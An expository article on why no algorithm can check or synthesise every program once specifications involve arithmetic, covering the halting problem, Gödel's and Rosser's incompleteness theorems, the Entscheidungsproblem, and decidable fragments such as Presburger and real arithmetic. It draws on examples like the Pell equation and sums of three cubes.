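# Why no algorithm can check or derive every program once specifications include arithmetic

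## Specifying, checking and deriving a program

Program verification is the task of establishing that a computer program does what it should. Program synthesis is the task of finding such a program in the first place. Both begin with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. Both also run into a limit that logicians found in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Once programs and specifications involve whole numbers with addition and multiplication, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, and no algorithm can find a correct program whenever one exists. (An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can carry out step by step, with no judgement of its own.)

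People can and do prove particular programs correct despite this limit. Exactly what it rules out depends on how a few terms are defined.

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. A sorting program, for example, should turn the input 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and its specification must state the general rule for every possible list. The rule has two conditions. No number in the output may be smaller than the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurs there. Without the second condition, a program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 would meet the specification. Together, the conditions determine the output but not the method, so many quite different sorting programs can be correct.

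There is still a gap, because a program may produce no output at all. A program that sorts most lists correctly but runs forever when a number occurs twice is partially correct, meaning that whenever it stops, its result is correct. A totally correct program always stops and gives a correct result. Insertion sort is totally correct because it puts each number in turn into its place among those already sorted, which takes only finitely many comparisons for a finite list. Partial correctness alone can be worth very little, since a program that runs forever on every input is partially correct for every specification.

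### Three tasks

Checking a program means determining whether it meets its specification on every possible input. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists shows only whether it sorts those lists correctly, and there are infinitely many others.

Deriving a program means producing one that meets a specification, starting from the specification alone. Sometimes no such program exists, for instance when the specification demands a whole number that is both even and odd. If one does exist, a method that could check every program would be enough to find it. Programs are finite texts, so a machine could in principle list them all, shortest first, and check each in turn until one passed, though this would be too slow to be practical.

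The remaining task is to check a supplied proof that a given program meets a given specification. An algorithm can always do this, more or less by definition. The textbook chapter *Is every theorem provable?* defines a proof system as an algorithm that takes the text of a statement and of a purported proof, and always halts with a verdict of valid or invalid. In a traditional system of axioms and rules, the algorithm confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The chapter argues that if no algorithm could check proofs, it would be hard to see in what sense the system was a proof system at all, since "trust me: it's true" could then pass for a proof.

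A proof can be invalid even though its conclusion is true, as with the many wrong proofs that 2 + 2 = 4. Being able to check proofs mechanically doesn't provide a quick way to find them, but a machine can try every text in order of length and will eventually find a proof if one exists.

A checker or proof system is sound if it never approves anything false, and complete if it approves everything true. A checker that certifies a program as "always stops" only if the program contains no loops and never calls itself is sound, because every such program stops. It is not complete, because it rejects insertion sort, which has loops but always stops. A checker that approves every program that correctly sorts a thousand sample lists is complete, because every correct sorting program passes, but it is not sound, because some incorrect programs pass too. It is trivial to make a checker sound by rejecting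 everything, or complete by approving everything, but difficult to make it both.

### A program that searches for solutions

Sorting is a little too simple to show where the difficulty starts. A better example is a program that looks for positive whole-number solutions of a polynomial equation, which is built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The program tries all positive whole numbers in turn and stops if it finds a solution. With two unknowns x and y, the order matters, because a program that fixed x = 1 and ran through every y would never get to x = 2. So the program tries (1, 1), then all pairs whose larger member is 2, then all pairs whose larger member is 3, and so on. Each batch is finite, so the program eventually reaches every pair unless it finds a solution first.

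The specification for this program is "never stops". Like "never divides by zero" or "never opens both valves at once", it requires that some event not happen at any of endlessly many steps. It translates directly into a statement of arithmetic, which is a statement about whole numbers built from addition, multiplication, equality, "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For the equation x² = 2y², the statement is "for all positive x and y, it is not the case that x·x = y·y + y·y". The program meets its specification exactly when that statement is true. Anyone who could check every such program could therefore answer many questions in number theory, though some equations are much harder to settle than others.

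A short proof shows that the program never stops for x² = 2y². If there were solutions, one of them would have the smallest x. In that solution x² is even, so x is even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Substituting x = 2z gives 4z² = 2y², or y² = 2z², so (y, z) is also a solution. But y is smaller than x, because x² is twice y², and this contradicts x being the smallest. The proof rules out infinitely many pairs, which running the program for any finite time could not do.

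With the equation x² − 61y² = 1, the program does stop, but the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The program has to try roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs to reach it, which takes just under a century at a billion pairs a second. Someone watching for fifty years would see no result, just as with x² = 2y². It is hard to tell from the equation how long the search will take. With 60 in place of 61, the program stops at x = 31 and y = 4, and with 62, at x = 63 and y = 8.

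Mathematicians call x² − dy² = 1, where d is a given positive whole number, the Pell equation. Bhaskara II, in India, had found the solution for d = 61 by 1150, using a method much faster than trial. *Solving the Pell equation* (Lenstra, 2008) notes that the Indian and English mathematicians who used such methods, and Euler after them, seem to have taken for granted that the method always produces a solution. It is obvious only that the method will find a solution if there is one. Lagrange published the first proof that there always is one, as long as d is not a perfect square, in 1773.

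Those two states of knowledge correspond to semi-decidable and decidable classes of questions. A class of yes-or-no questions is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". The questions "does this polynomial equation have a solution in positive whole numbers?", taken over all polynomial equations, form a semi-decidable class, and the searching program is the algorithm. A class is decidable if one algorithm always answers correctly in finite time. The questions "does x² − dy² = 1 have a solution in positive whole numbers?", one for each d, form a decidable class, because the answer is "no" if d is a perfect square and "yes" otherwise. Lagrange's proof made it unnecessary to search for a solution to answer them.

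Without such a theorem, it is hard to know when to give up a search. Lenstra describes a cattle problem, credited by scholars to Archimedes, that comes down to a Pell equation with d = 410,286,423,278,424. In 1867 the German mathematician C. F. Meyer tried to solve it with the continued fraction method, which proceeds in steps until a pattern repeats. He stopped after 240 steps, before the pattern had repeated. Its length is 203,254. The number of cattle in the smallest solution to the whole problem has 206,545 digits. The searching program would also stop on this equation in the mathematical sense, which requires only that it finish after a finite number of steps.

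Lagrange's theorem guaranteed that what Meyer was looking for existed, but nobody had such a guarantee for the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. The search runs over all integers, so the program tries all triples with members between −1 and 1, then between −2 and 2, and so on. For some numbers in place of 42, it is easy to prove that the program never stops. A cube always leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, and no three such remainders add up to a number that leaves remainder 4 or 5. That rules out 4, 5, 13, 14 and so on, but 42 leaves remainder 6, so this proof does not apply to it.

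So people searched. Miller and Woollett began in 1954, on the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, with all the numbers up to 100, and by the spring of 2019 only 42 was left. The solution came on 6 September 2019, according to Quanta Magazine (2019):

(−80,538,738,812,075,974)³ + 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 42.

The plain searching program would have had to try more than 10⁵¹ triples to find the solution for 42. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, used a much better method, based on the fact that x + y always divides x³ + y³. If the three cubes add up to 42, then x + y must divide 42 − z³. Their program therefore ran through possible values d of x + y, ignoring the sign, and for each d considered only those z for which d divides 42 − z³. For each such pair of d and z, it tested whether a certain number was a perfect square, which is the condition for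 whole numbers x and y to exist. Even so, the search ran on a grid of about 500,000 personal computers. Together with a search for a new solution for 3, it took several hundred core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year.

Before a solution for 42 was found, the evidence was, if anything, misleading, because it could reasonably have been taken as a hint that none existed. Heath-Brown conjectured in 1992 that every number without the remainder obstruction is a sum of three cubes in infinitely many ways, and gave a formula for how many solutions to expect. In Booker and Sutherland's comparison, the formula gives about 3.9 expected solutions for 42 with all three members up to 10¹⁵, but there are none. An earlier search by Booker had covered every triple whose smallest member, ignoring signs, is at most 10¹⁶, and had also found no solution. In the solution eventually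 found, the smallest member is about 1.26 × 10¹⁶, not far above that limit.

Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026) lists 114 as the smallest unresolved case, a position 42 once held. The case was still open in July 2026. A submission consists of just three integers, which anyone can check by exact arithmetic. A solution is therefore a mechanically checkable proof that the program stops. If there is no solution, showing that the program never stops will take a quite different kind of proof, which nobody has yet.

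It is also unknown whether an algorithm can decide, for every integer k, whether k is a sum of three cubes. If Heath-Brown's conjecture is true, a simple algorithm can do this by dividing k by 9 and answering "no" if the remainder is 4 or 5 and "yes" otherwise. It would answer "yes" for 114 without finding the three cubes.

### Hilbert's question

Each of these equations seems to need its own idea, but in 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a general procedure for polynomial equations, the tenth in a famous list of problems. *Is every theorem provable?* quotes a passage from the same year in which Hilbert declared that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*" ("we shall not know"), and that every definite problem must yield to a finite number of purely logical steps. In 1928, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a much more general procedure.

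Hilbert and Ackermann's question, known as the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", applied to symbols that can take any meaning. A statement is valid if it is true whatever its symbols mean. "If everything is red, then nothing is not red" is valid because it stays true with any other property in place of "red". Hilbert and Ackermann wanted one algorithm that would determine, correctly and in finite time, whether any given statement of this logic is valid.

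Numbers do not appear in the question, but an algorithm of this kind would determine whether each of the searching programs stops. Let A be a short list of true axioms about whole numbers, enough to work out any sum or product, and let S be the statement that a given equation has a solution. If there is a solution, S follows from A, because substituting the numbers and calculating proves it. If there is no solution, S is false while the axioms in A are true, so S does not follow from them. The statement "if A, then S" is therefore valid exactly when the program searching for a solution stops. By deciding whether such statements are valid, Hilbert's algorithm would settle the case of 114 and every other equation.

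Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Their result rules out one method for all cases, but by itself it implies nothing about any single case. For 114, consider two one-line programs, one that prints "stops" and one that prints "never stops". One of them gives the right answer, although nobody knows which, so an algorithm that answers the question correctly exists. Any single yes-or-no question is therefore decidable in the technical sense. The same is true of any finite list of questions, since a program can contain a table of the right answers. Only an infinite class of questions, which no table can cover, can lack an algorithm that answers them all correctly. Whether every attempt at a proof could fail for some particular equation is a separate question, and the answer depends on which axioms and rules of proof one accepts.

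## Gödel, Church and Turing: arithmetic can describe computation (1931 to 1936)

A program that searches for solutions of an equation is easy to describe in arithmetic, because the equation is already written in arithmetic. Most programs contain no such equation. They change variables and repeat loops, and it is not obvious that addition, multiplication and logic are enough to express what they do. In 1930 Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician in Vienna, found a way to describe formal proofs in arithmetic, and his method also works for programs.

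### A run packed into two numbers

A program with one variable, x, might repeat a single step while x is not 1. The step sets x to 0 if x is 2, and otherwise adds 1 to x. If x starts at 2, it becomes 0, then 1, and the program stops. If x starts at 3, it becomes 4, then 5, and so on, and the program never stops.

A state is everything a program has stored at one moment, which here is the value of x. A run that stops is a finite sequence of states. So "the program stops" means that there is a finite sequence of states with the right first and last members, in which each state leads to the next in one step. Arithmetic cannot directly express "there is a finite sequence". It has only "there is a number", and since a run can have any length, no fixed supply of variables is enough to list its states.

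Gödel's solution was to pack the whole sequence, however long, into two numbers a and b. In modern notation, the function that unpacks them is

β(a, b, i) = a mod (1 + b(1 + i)),

where "mod" stands for the remainder on division. With a = 1521 and b = 6, the divisors for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 7, 13 and 19. Since 1521 = 217·7 + 2 = 117·13 + 0 = 80·19 + 1, the remainders are 2, 0 and 1, which is the run of the little program.

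Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, proved that suitable a and b exist for every finite sequence. For a sequence of k numbers, let m be the largest among k and the numbers themselves, and let b be m!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. For 2, 0, 1 this gives m = 3 and b = 6. The divisors are then 1 + m!, 1 + 2·m! and so on up to 1 + k·m!. No two of them share a prime factor. Such a prime would also divide their difference, which is m! times a number smaller than m, so it would divide m! itself. But then each divisor would leave remainder 1 when divided by that prime, so the prime could not be a factor. By the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result of number theory, if no two divisors share a prime factor, some number a leaves any chosen remainders when divided by them. For the divisors 7, 13 and 19 and the remainders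 2, 0 and 1, the only such a below 7·13·19 = 1729 is 1521.

With β available, "the program stops when x starts at 2" becomes:

There exist a, b and k such that β(a, b, 0) = 2, β(a, b, k) = 1, and for every i less than k, one step takes β(a, b, i) to β(a, b, i + 1).

The remaining phrases also reduce to arithmetic. "u leads to v by one step" means that u is not 1, and either u = 2 and v = 0, or u is not 2 and v = u + 1. "β(a, b, i) = r" means that r is less than 1 + b(1 + i) and that a = q·(1 + b(1 + i)) + r for some q. "u is less than v" means that u + w + 1 = v for some w. The sentence is true because its conditions hold for a = 1521, b = 6 and k = 2. It is false if the starting value is 3 instead of 2.

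A language with powers as well would make the packing easier, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, but Gödel's method needs only addition and multiplication. It does need to multiply variables by each other, so it fails in some weaker arithmetics. Gödel didn't have this device at first. According to Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, his original version of the theorem relied on a richer language in which sequences are easy to handle. When he announced it in Königsberg in September 1930, John von Neumann asked whether it would also work in plain number theory, and Gödel then found the trick with remainders. Mathlib's *Gödel's Beta Function Lemma* now contains a machine-checked proof that it works. (Mathlib is a library of mathematics for the proof-checking language Lean.)

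Even when a program has many variables, each of its states is a finite text, which can be turned into a number, for instance by treating its characters as digits. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*, carries out the translation for a small programming language with assignments, branches and "while" loops. Kim describes the formula for a loop as "guess-and-check" because it requires that a sequence of states exist (the guess) and that each state follow from the one before (the check).

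Translating a single program, an interpreter, into arithmetic is enough to cover every program. An interpreter takes the text of any program e and an input x, and runs e on x. Turing described one in 1936, his "universal machine". Its translation yields a single formula, Stops(e, x), that is true exactly when program e stops on input x. Because programs are texts and texts can be encoded as numbers, the formula applies to any program e and any input x, including e itself.

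### Why no algorithm decides whether programs stop

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program stops on a given input. No algorithm solves it, and the usual proof of this is short.

1. Suppose there is an algorithm H that takes any program p and any input x, and always answers correctly either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program q that takes a program p as its input and begins by using H to find out whether p stops when its input is p itself.
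3. If the answer is "stops", q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", q stops.
4. So for every program p, q stops on p exactly when p does not stop on p.
5. Since q is itself a program, this holds for p = q. So q stops on q exactly when q does not stop on q.
6. That is a contradiction, and everything in it except H is easy to build. So H does not exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be laid out in a table with one row for each program and one column for each program used as input. The diagonal contains the entries for programs run on their own text. Since q reverses every diagonal entry, q's row would have to differ from every row in the table, including itself.

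The argument also identifies a specific input on which any program proposed as H fails. One can write the corresponding q from the program's text, and the program will give either the wrong answer or no answer about whether q stops on q. For example, if the program answers "runs forever" for anything that hasn't stopped after a million steps, the corresponding q stops shortly after a million steps.

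An algorithm can detect some endless loops, because a program that returns to exactly the same state as before will repeat itself forever. But the program above never returns to an earlier state when it starts from 3, and neither does a search through ever larger triples of cubes. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that algorithms can recognise the programs that stop and those that repeat a state, so the only difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating a state.

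Turing's 1936 paper doesn't mention halting, though textbooks usually credit it with this proof. His machines were meant to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar proof to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that no machine can determine whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. That problem is nearly the same as the halting problem, since one can change any program so that it prints a special symbol just before stopping, or so that it stops when it prints one.

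In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing began with a different question, whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, and he called a machine that does "circle-free". If a test could answer this for every machine, one could use it to list all the circle-free machines and build a new one whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. The new machine would be circle-free but different from every machine on the list, which is a contradiction. Turing thought this proof sound but worried that readers might feel "there must be something wrong", so he gave another, in which the new machine copies the nth machine's nth digit instead. When this machine reaches its own place in the list, it has to work out a digit by first working out that same digit, so it never prints another one. But if the test worked on every machine, the new machine would print digits forever, so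 no such test can exist.

These proofs are about Turing's machines, so concluding that no algorithm exists requires a further argument. Turing considered a person calculating with pencil and paper, who has a limited number of symbols and states of mind and can take in only so many symbols at once. One of his machines can do the same work step by step. He admitted that arguments of this kind are ultimately "appeals to intuition", since nobody had defined "algorithm" independently. Some other evidence came from Alonzo Church, in Princeton, who had proposed a definition that looked quite different. In an appendix dated August 1936, Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions agree, and the same has held for every general-purpose programming language since.

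### From halting to truth and proof

If an algorithm could decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true, it could decide the sentence Stops(e, x) for every program e and input x, and so solve the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so arithmetic is undecidable.

Suppose next that F is a sound proof system for arithmetic whose proofs an algorithm can check. If F were complete, then for every e and x it would prove either Stops(e, x) or its negation, whichever is true. An algorithm could then check all texts in order of length until it found a proof of one or the other, which would again solve the halting problem. So F is incomplete, meaning that some true sentence of arithmetic has no proof in F. *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* presents this argument, and *Arithmetical Definability* calls its conclusion the "semantic" version of Gödel's theorem because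 it is about systems whose theorems are true.

If a program stops, a system that can do basic calculations can prove that it stops, because the complete run can be written out and checked line by line. So the only true sentences about halting that such a system can fail to prove are those of the form "program e never stops on input x". The statement that no three integer cubes add up to 114 has this form. It might be true and unprovable in some standard system, though the theorem gives no reason to think so. A proof that a sound system of this kind can neither prove nor refute the statement would show that it is true, because if three such cubes existed, the system could refute the statement by calculating their sum.

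Church and Turing's negative answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question follows in the same way. The translation that turned searches for solutions into questions of validity works for every program once Stops(e, x) is available, so an algorithm for validity would solve the halting problem. Church published a proof first, using his own definition of computability. Turing proved it independently by writing, for each machine, a logical formula meaning that the machine prints 0 at some point.

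Validity in first-order logic and truth in arithmetic are both undecidable, but validity is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every valid statement. Gödel showed in his 1929 dissertation that every valid statement has a proof from the usual logical axioms and rules, so an algorithm can search for that proof. No algorithm can confirm every true sentence of arithmetic and no false one. If one could, running it on a sentence and its negation at the same time would show which was true, and arithmetical truth would be decidable.

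Turing described his result as quite different from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular statements that a certain system neither proves nor refutes. Turing showed that no general method can determine which statements are provable. If every statement were either provable or refutable, one could determine whether a given statement is provable by listing all proofs until one proved or refuted it.

### Gödel's own proof

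Gödel published his theorem five years before Church and Turing's results, so he could not start from the halting problem. He worked with a particular system based on *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and constructed an explicit sentence that the system could neither prove nor refute.

Gödel first turned the texts of the system into numbers. Each symbol has a code, such as 1 for "0" and 3 for "f", which means "the next number after". The codes of a text's symbols become the exponents of successive prime numbers. The text "f0", a name for the number 1, gets the number 2³·3¹ = 24, and "ff0", a name for 2, gets 2³·3³·5¹ = 1080. Factorising the number recovers the text. A proof is a sequence of such texts and gets a number in the same way. In 45 definitions that build on one another, he constructed a relation between numbers that holds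 exactly when one is the number of a proof and the other is the number of the sentence proved. The remainder trick expresses this relation in plain arithmetic.

The next step uses the diagonal trick again. The formula "putting the number p into the formula with number p yields a sentence that has no proof" has a blank, p, and a number of its own. Putting that number into the blank yields a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no proof in the system.

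If the system proved G, some number would encode the proof. The system could prove this by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. It would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a sentence and its negation. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

To show that the system doesn't prove the negation of G either, Gödel needed a stronger assumption, ω-consistency. It rules out a system that proves "some number has this property" while proving, separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not have it. A system can be consistent without being ω-consistent. For example, adding the negation of G to a consistent system as a new axiom leaves it consistent, because otherwise the original system would have proved G. But the enlarged system proves that some number encodes a proof of G in the original system,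 and also proves of each particular number that it does not encode one. It therefore proves that a program searching for such a proof stops, although the program runs forever.

J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough if one uses a different sentence. Let R be the sentence "for every proof of R, there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller number". Suppose that a consistent system proves R, with a proof whose number is m. Then there is no proof of the negation, and the system can confirm by calculation that no number below m encodes one. The system therefore proves the negation of R, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that it proves the negation of R, with a proof whose number is n. Then there is no proof of R, and the system can confirm by calculation that no number up to n encodes one. Any proof of R would therefore have a number larger than n, which is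 the number of a proof of the negation. So the system proves R, again a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first incompleteness theorem in the form that includes Rosser's improvement. In any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove. This form is more general than the version derived from halting, because it does not assume that everything the system proves is true.

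According to Zach, Gödel came to these results while trying to contribute to Hilbert's programme, the plan to put mathematics into a formal system and then prove the system consistent. For this he needed to define "true sentence of arithmetic" within arithmetic, and he noticed that this was impossible. Alfred Tarski later published that result, now known as the undefinability of truth.

The proof uses the same argument, with "true" in place of "has a proof". Suppose that some formula of arithmetic picked out exactly the numbers of true sentences. Then one could write the formula "putting the number p into the formula with number p yields a sentence that is not true" and substitute this formula's own number for p. The resulting sentence would be true exactly when it is not true, so no formula can pick out the true sentences. But a formula can define provability in a given system, so the provable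 sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. Undefinability is stronger than undecidability. For example, the halting problem is undecidable, but the formula Stops(e, x) defines it.

The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The argument that a consistent system does not prove G is elementary enough for the system itself to carry out. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the proof essentially formalises this argument within the system, so that the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved "this system is consistent", it would prove G, which no consistent system of this kind does. The theorem matters again for programs that check their own successors. Gödel only sketched the proof, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed version in 1939.

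### Checking a program against its specification

No algorithm can check every program against even a specification as simple as "returns 1 on every input". This can be shown by a reduction, a computable translation of one problem into another. Given any program e and input x, adding a few lines to e produces a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x and then returns 1. The new program returns 1 on every input if e stops on x and never returns anything otherwise. An algorithm that could check the new program would therefore decide whether e stops on x.

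Checking remains undecidable even if every program to be checked is guaranteed to stop. The new program is partially correct whether or not e stops on x, so checking it comes down to telling whether it stops. A small change gives a program that always stops. On input n, it runs e on x for up to n steps and returns 0 if e has stopped by then and 1 otherwise. It returns 1 on every input exactly when e never stops on x, so checking whether it always returns 1 would decide whether e stops on x.

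Since no algorithm can check every program, no sound proof system can prove every correct program correct. Given a sound system F, we can write a correct program that F cannot prove correct. Let g be a program that takes a program p and a number n, and checks whether any text of at most n characters is a valid proof in F of the sentence "program p, given p and any number, returns 1". If g finds such a proof, it returns 0, and otherwise it returns 1. It always stops, because there are only finitely many such texts and checking a proof always ends.

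Now give g its own text as p. Suppose F proves "program g, given g and any number, returns 1". If the proof is N characters long, g finds it when n is N and returns 0. The sentence is then false, which contradicts our assumption that F is sound. So no such proof exists, and g returns 1 for every n. The program therefore meets its specification, but F cannot prove that it does.

### Two misreadings

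The last paragraph proves that g is correct by assuming that F is sound. F cannot prove this assumption, but a stronger system can include it. Gödel's theorem states that every suitable system leaves some truth unproved, and it can be a different truth each time. Any true sentence is provable in some sound system, if only because one can add the sentence as an axiom. People often misread the theorem as saying that some truths are unprovable in every system, and Zach mentions writers who conclude that some truths can never be known.

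Adding the undecidable sentence as an axiom requires knowing beforehand that it is true. There are more principled ways to extend the system. Gödel observed in a footnote that his undecidable sentences become decidable when the system gains higher types, so that its sentences can also refer to classes of classes, and so on beyond the levels it already had. Each stronger system then has a new undecidable sentence of its own and another version of g.

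The other misreading is that people can do something that machines cannot. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose did so in 1994. They argued, roughly, that if a human mind were equivalent to some formal system, the human could still see that the system's sentence G is true, even though the system cannot prove G, so the mind is not equivalent to the system.

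The argument is weakest in its claim that the human can see that G is true. The proof above shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, the human would also have to know that the system is consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a few familiar axioms about whole numbers, but it is much less reasonable for a system that is supposed to reproduce everything a person could ever come to believe, since such a system would presumably be enormous and might well contain mistakes.

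Even experts have been wrong about consistency proofs for quite simple systems. Hilbert claimed in 1928 that his school had proved basic number theory consistent. Zach recounts that by January 1931 Gödel, Bernays and von Neumann had realized that the proof, by Wilhelm Ackermann, must contain errors, because Gödel's theorem ruled out a proof of that kind. Gerhard Gentzen gave a correct proof in 1936, using a method that goes beyond the system itself. If a person may accept a system's consistency on such grounds and conclude that G is true, a machine can be programmed to do the same.

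## How much arithmetic it takes (1929 to 1970)

Gödel's way of encoding a run as two numbers fails in a language that has only addition, where the questions can become decidable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's in Warsaw, published an algorithm that decides whether any arithmetic statement without multiplication is true. Logicians now call this language linear arithmetic, or Presburger arithmetic.

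Linear arithmetic can express more than its name suggests. Comparison can be defined using addition, and so can multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x. Linear arithmetic can therefore state that 7 is the largest amount that can't be paid exactly with coins worth 3 and 5, meaning that no x and y give 7 = 3x + 5y, but for every n above 7 some x and y give n = 3x + 5y. Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, contrasts "every number is even or odd", which is in the language, with "only 1 divides both x and x + 1", which is not, because it requires one variable to divide another.

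### Getting rid of "there exists"

Presburger's method, quantifier elimination, removes the phrases "there exists" and "for all" one at a time. For example, "there exists an x with 2x = y" becomes "y is even". Addition and comparison are not enough to express "y is even" without "there exists", so Presburger added a phrase to the language for each fixed divisor, such as "2 divides" and "3 divides".

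A slightly harder example is "some x has y < 3x and 3x < z", which means that a multiple of 3 lies strictly between y and z. If any multiple of 3 lies there, the first one after y does, and that is y + 1, y + 2 or y + 3. So the statement is equivalent to "3 divides y + 1 and y + 1 < z, or 3 divides y + 2 and y + 2 < z, or 3 divides y + 3 and y + 3 < z", which doesn't contain x. When x has different coefficients in different places, the algorithm first scales the inequalities until the coefficients agree. When there are several lower bounds, it tries the first few numbers after each.

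"For all x, P" needs no separate treatment, since it means "there is no x for which P is false". The algorithm starts with the innermost phrase and works outwards until no variables are left, and then it only has to calculate. For example, removing x from "for every y there is an x with y = 2x or y = 2x + 1" leaves "for every y, 2 divides y or 2 divides y + 1". Only the remainder of y on division by 2 matters, so it is enough to try 0 and 1. The condition holds for both, so the statement is true.

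This was Presburger's Master's thesis. In *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Haase recounts a legend that Tarski thought the result too simple for a doctorate, but says there is not enough evidence for it. Hilbert regarded the result as a first step towards completing his programme.

The algorithm always finishes, but it can take a very long time, and no other algorithm can avoid this. In *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1974, bound stated here as in the 1998 reprint), Fischer and Rabin proved that for linear arithmetic there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for all large enough n. If c were 1, the bound for a sentence of ten symbols would be a number with 309 digits. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs in any complete system whose axioms are easy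 to recognise, so some fairly short truths about addition have only extremely long proofs.

But those sentences are unusual. Haase notes that the high lower bounds need sentences in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate more and more often, and most applications have few alternations. With only "there exists" and a fixed number of variables, the problem takes polynomial time. In 2024, Haase, Krishna and colleagues showed how to remove a whole block of "there exists" phrases in singly exponential time (*An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic*), although earlier work had claimed that doubly exponential time was unavoidable.

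### How little one has to add

Whole numbers with multiplication but no addition are also decidable, so neither operation causes undecidability by itself. Adding multiplication to linear arithmetic makes it undecidable. Adding only squaring has the same effect, because a = bc exactly when (b + c)² = b² + c² + 2a. Brown and Konieczny (2025), in *Decidability of Extensions of Presburger Arithmetic by Hardy Field Functions*, credit this observation to Tarski in 1953.

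In a 2026 talk with the same title, Brown and Konieczny list Putnam's 1957 result that the property "is a square" suffices. One can recover squaring from it, since y = x² exactly when y and y + 2x + 1 are both squares and no square lies between them. Julia Robinson proved in 1949 that "x divides y", for variables x and y, also suffices. For positive x, the smallest positive number that both x and x + 1 divide is x² + x, and subtracting x gives x².

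Adding even the square root, rounded to the nearest whole number, makes linear arithmetic undecidable. The largest x whose rounded square root is n is n² + n, so squaring can again be defined. Brown and Konieczny proved undecidability for a large class of rounded functions, including x^1.9 and √x·log x. The class consists roughly of well-behaved functions that grow like some power of x other than x itself. Adding 2^x leaves linear arithmetic decidable, even though 2^x grows much faster than these functions.

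### Real numbers and whole numbers

Multiplication does not make statements about the real numbers undecidable. Tarski found a decision method for those with addition, multiplication and order, again by eliminating quantifiers. For example, "Some real x satisfies x² + px + q = 0" becomes p² ≥ 4q. He began the work in 1930 and planned to publish it in Paris in 1939, but the war delayed it until the RAND Corporation took an interest in 1948, according to UC Press' *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*.

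The real numbers are easier to handle than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because statements about the reals are different statements. The equation x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers, but over the reals x = √2 and y = 1 solve it. Similarly, x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 has the real solution x = ∛114, y = z = 0. Tarski's algorithm correctly returns "yes" for both equations over the reals, but this doesn't settle whether either has a solution in whole numbers.

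The language of real arithmetic also cannot define the whole numbers. Eliminating quantifiers turns any statement about a single real x into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial that isn't always zero has only finitely many roots, so the values of x that satisfy the statement form finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no statement in this language is true of exactly them. The encoding of runs by remainders needs whole numbers, so it can't be used here.

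Solving Tarski's problem also takes a lot of computation, doubly exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Davenport, in *On the Brown–Davenport construction*, traces this result to a construction by Joos Heintz. Still, Meyer pointed out in 1974 that linear arithmetic is computationally harder than the reals, even though its decidability is much easier to prove.

For whole numbers with both operations, one might hope to regain decidability by using weaker axioms. Raphael Robinson showed in 1950 how weak they can be without this helping. His theory Q, as Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, presents it, has seven axioms. Writing Sx for the next number after x, they are:

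- if Sx = Sy, then x = y
- Sx is never 0
- every number except 0 is Sx for some x
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x · 0 = 0
- x · Sy = x · y + x

Q has no principle of induction, which proves a statement for all numbers by proving it for 0 and showing that it passes from each number to the next. As a result, Q cannot even prove that 0 + x = x for every x. Its axioms also hold for the whole numbers together with two extra objects, a and b, each of which is its own next number. Multiplication can be defined to fit the axioms, and addition follows the rules x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, so 0 + a is b rather than a.

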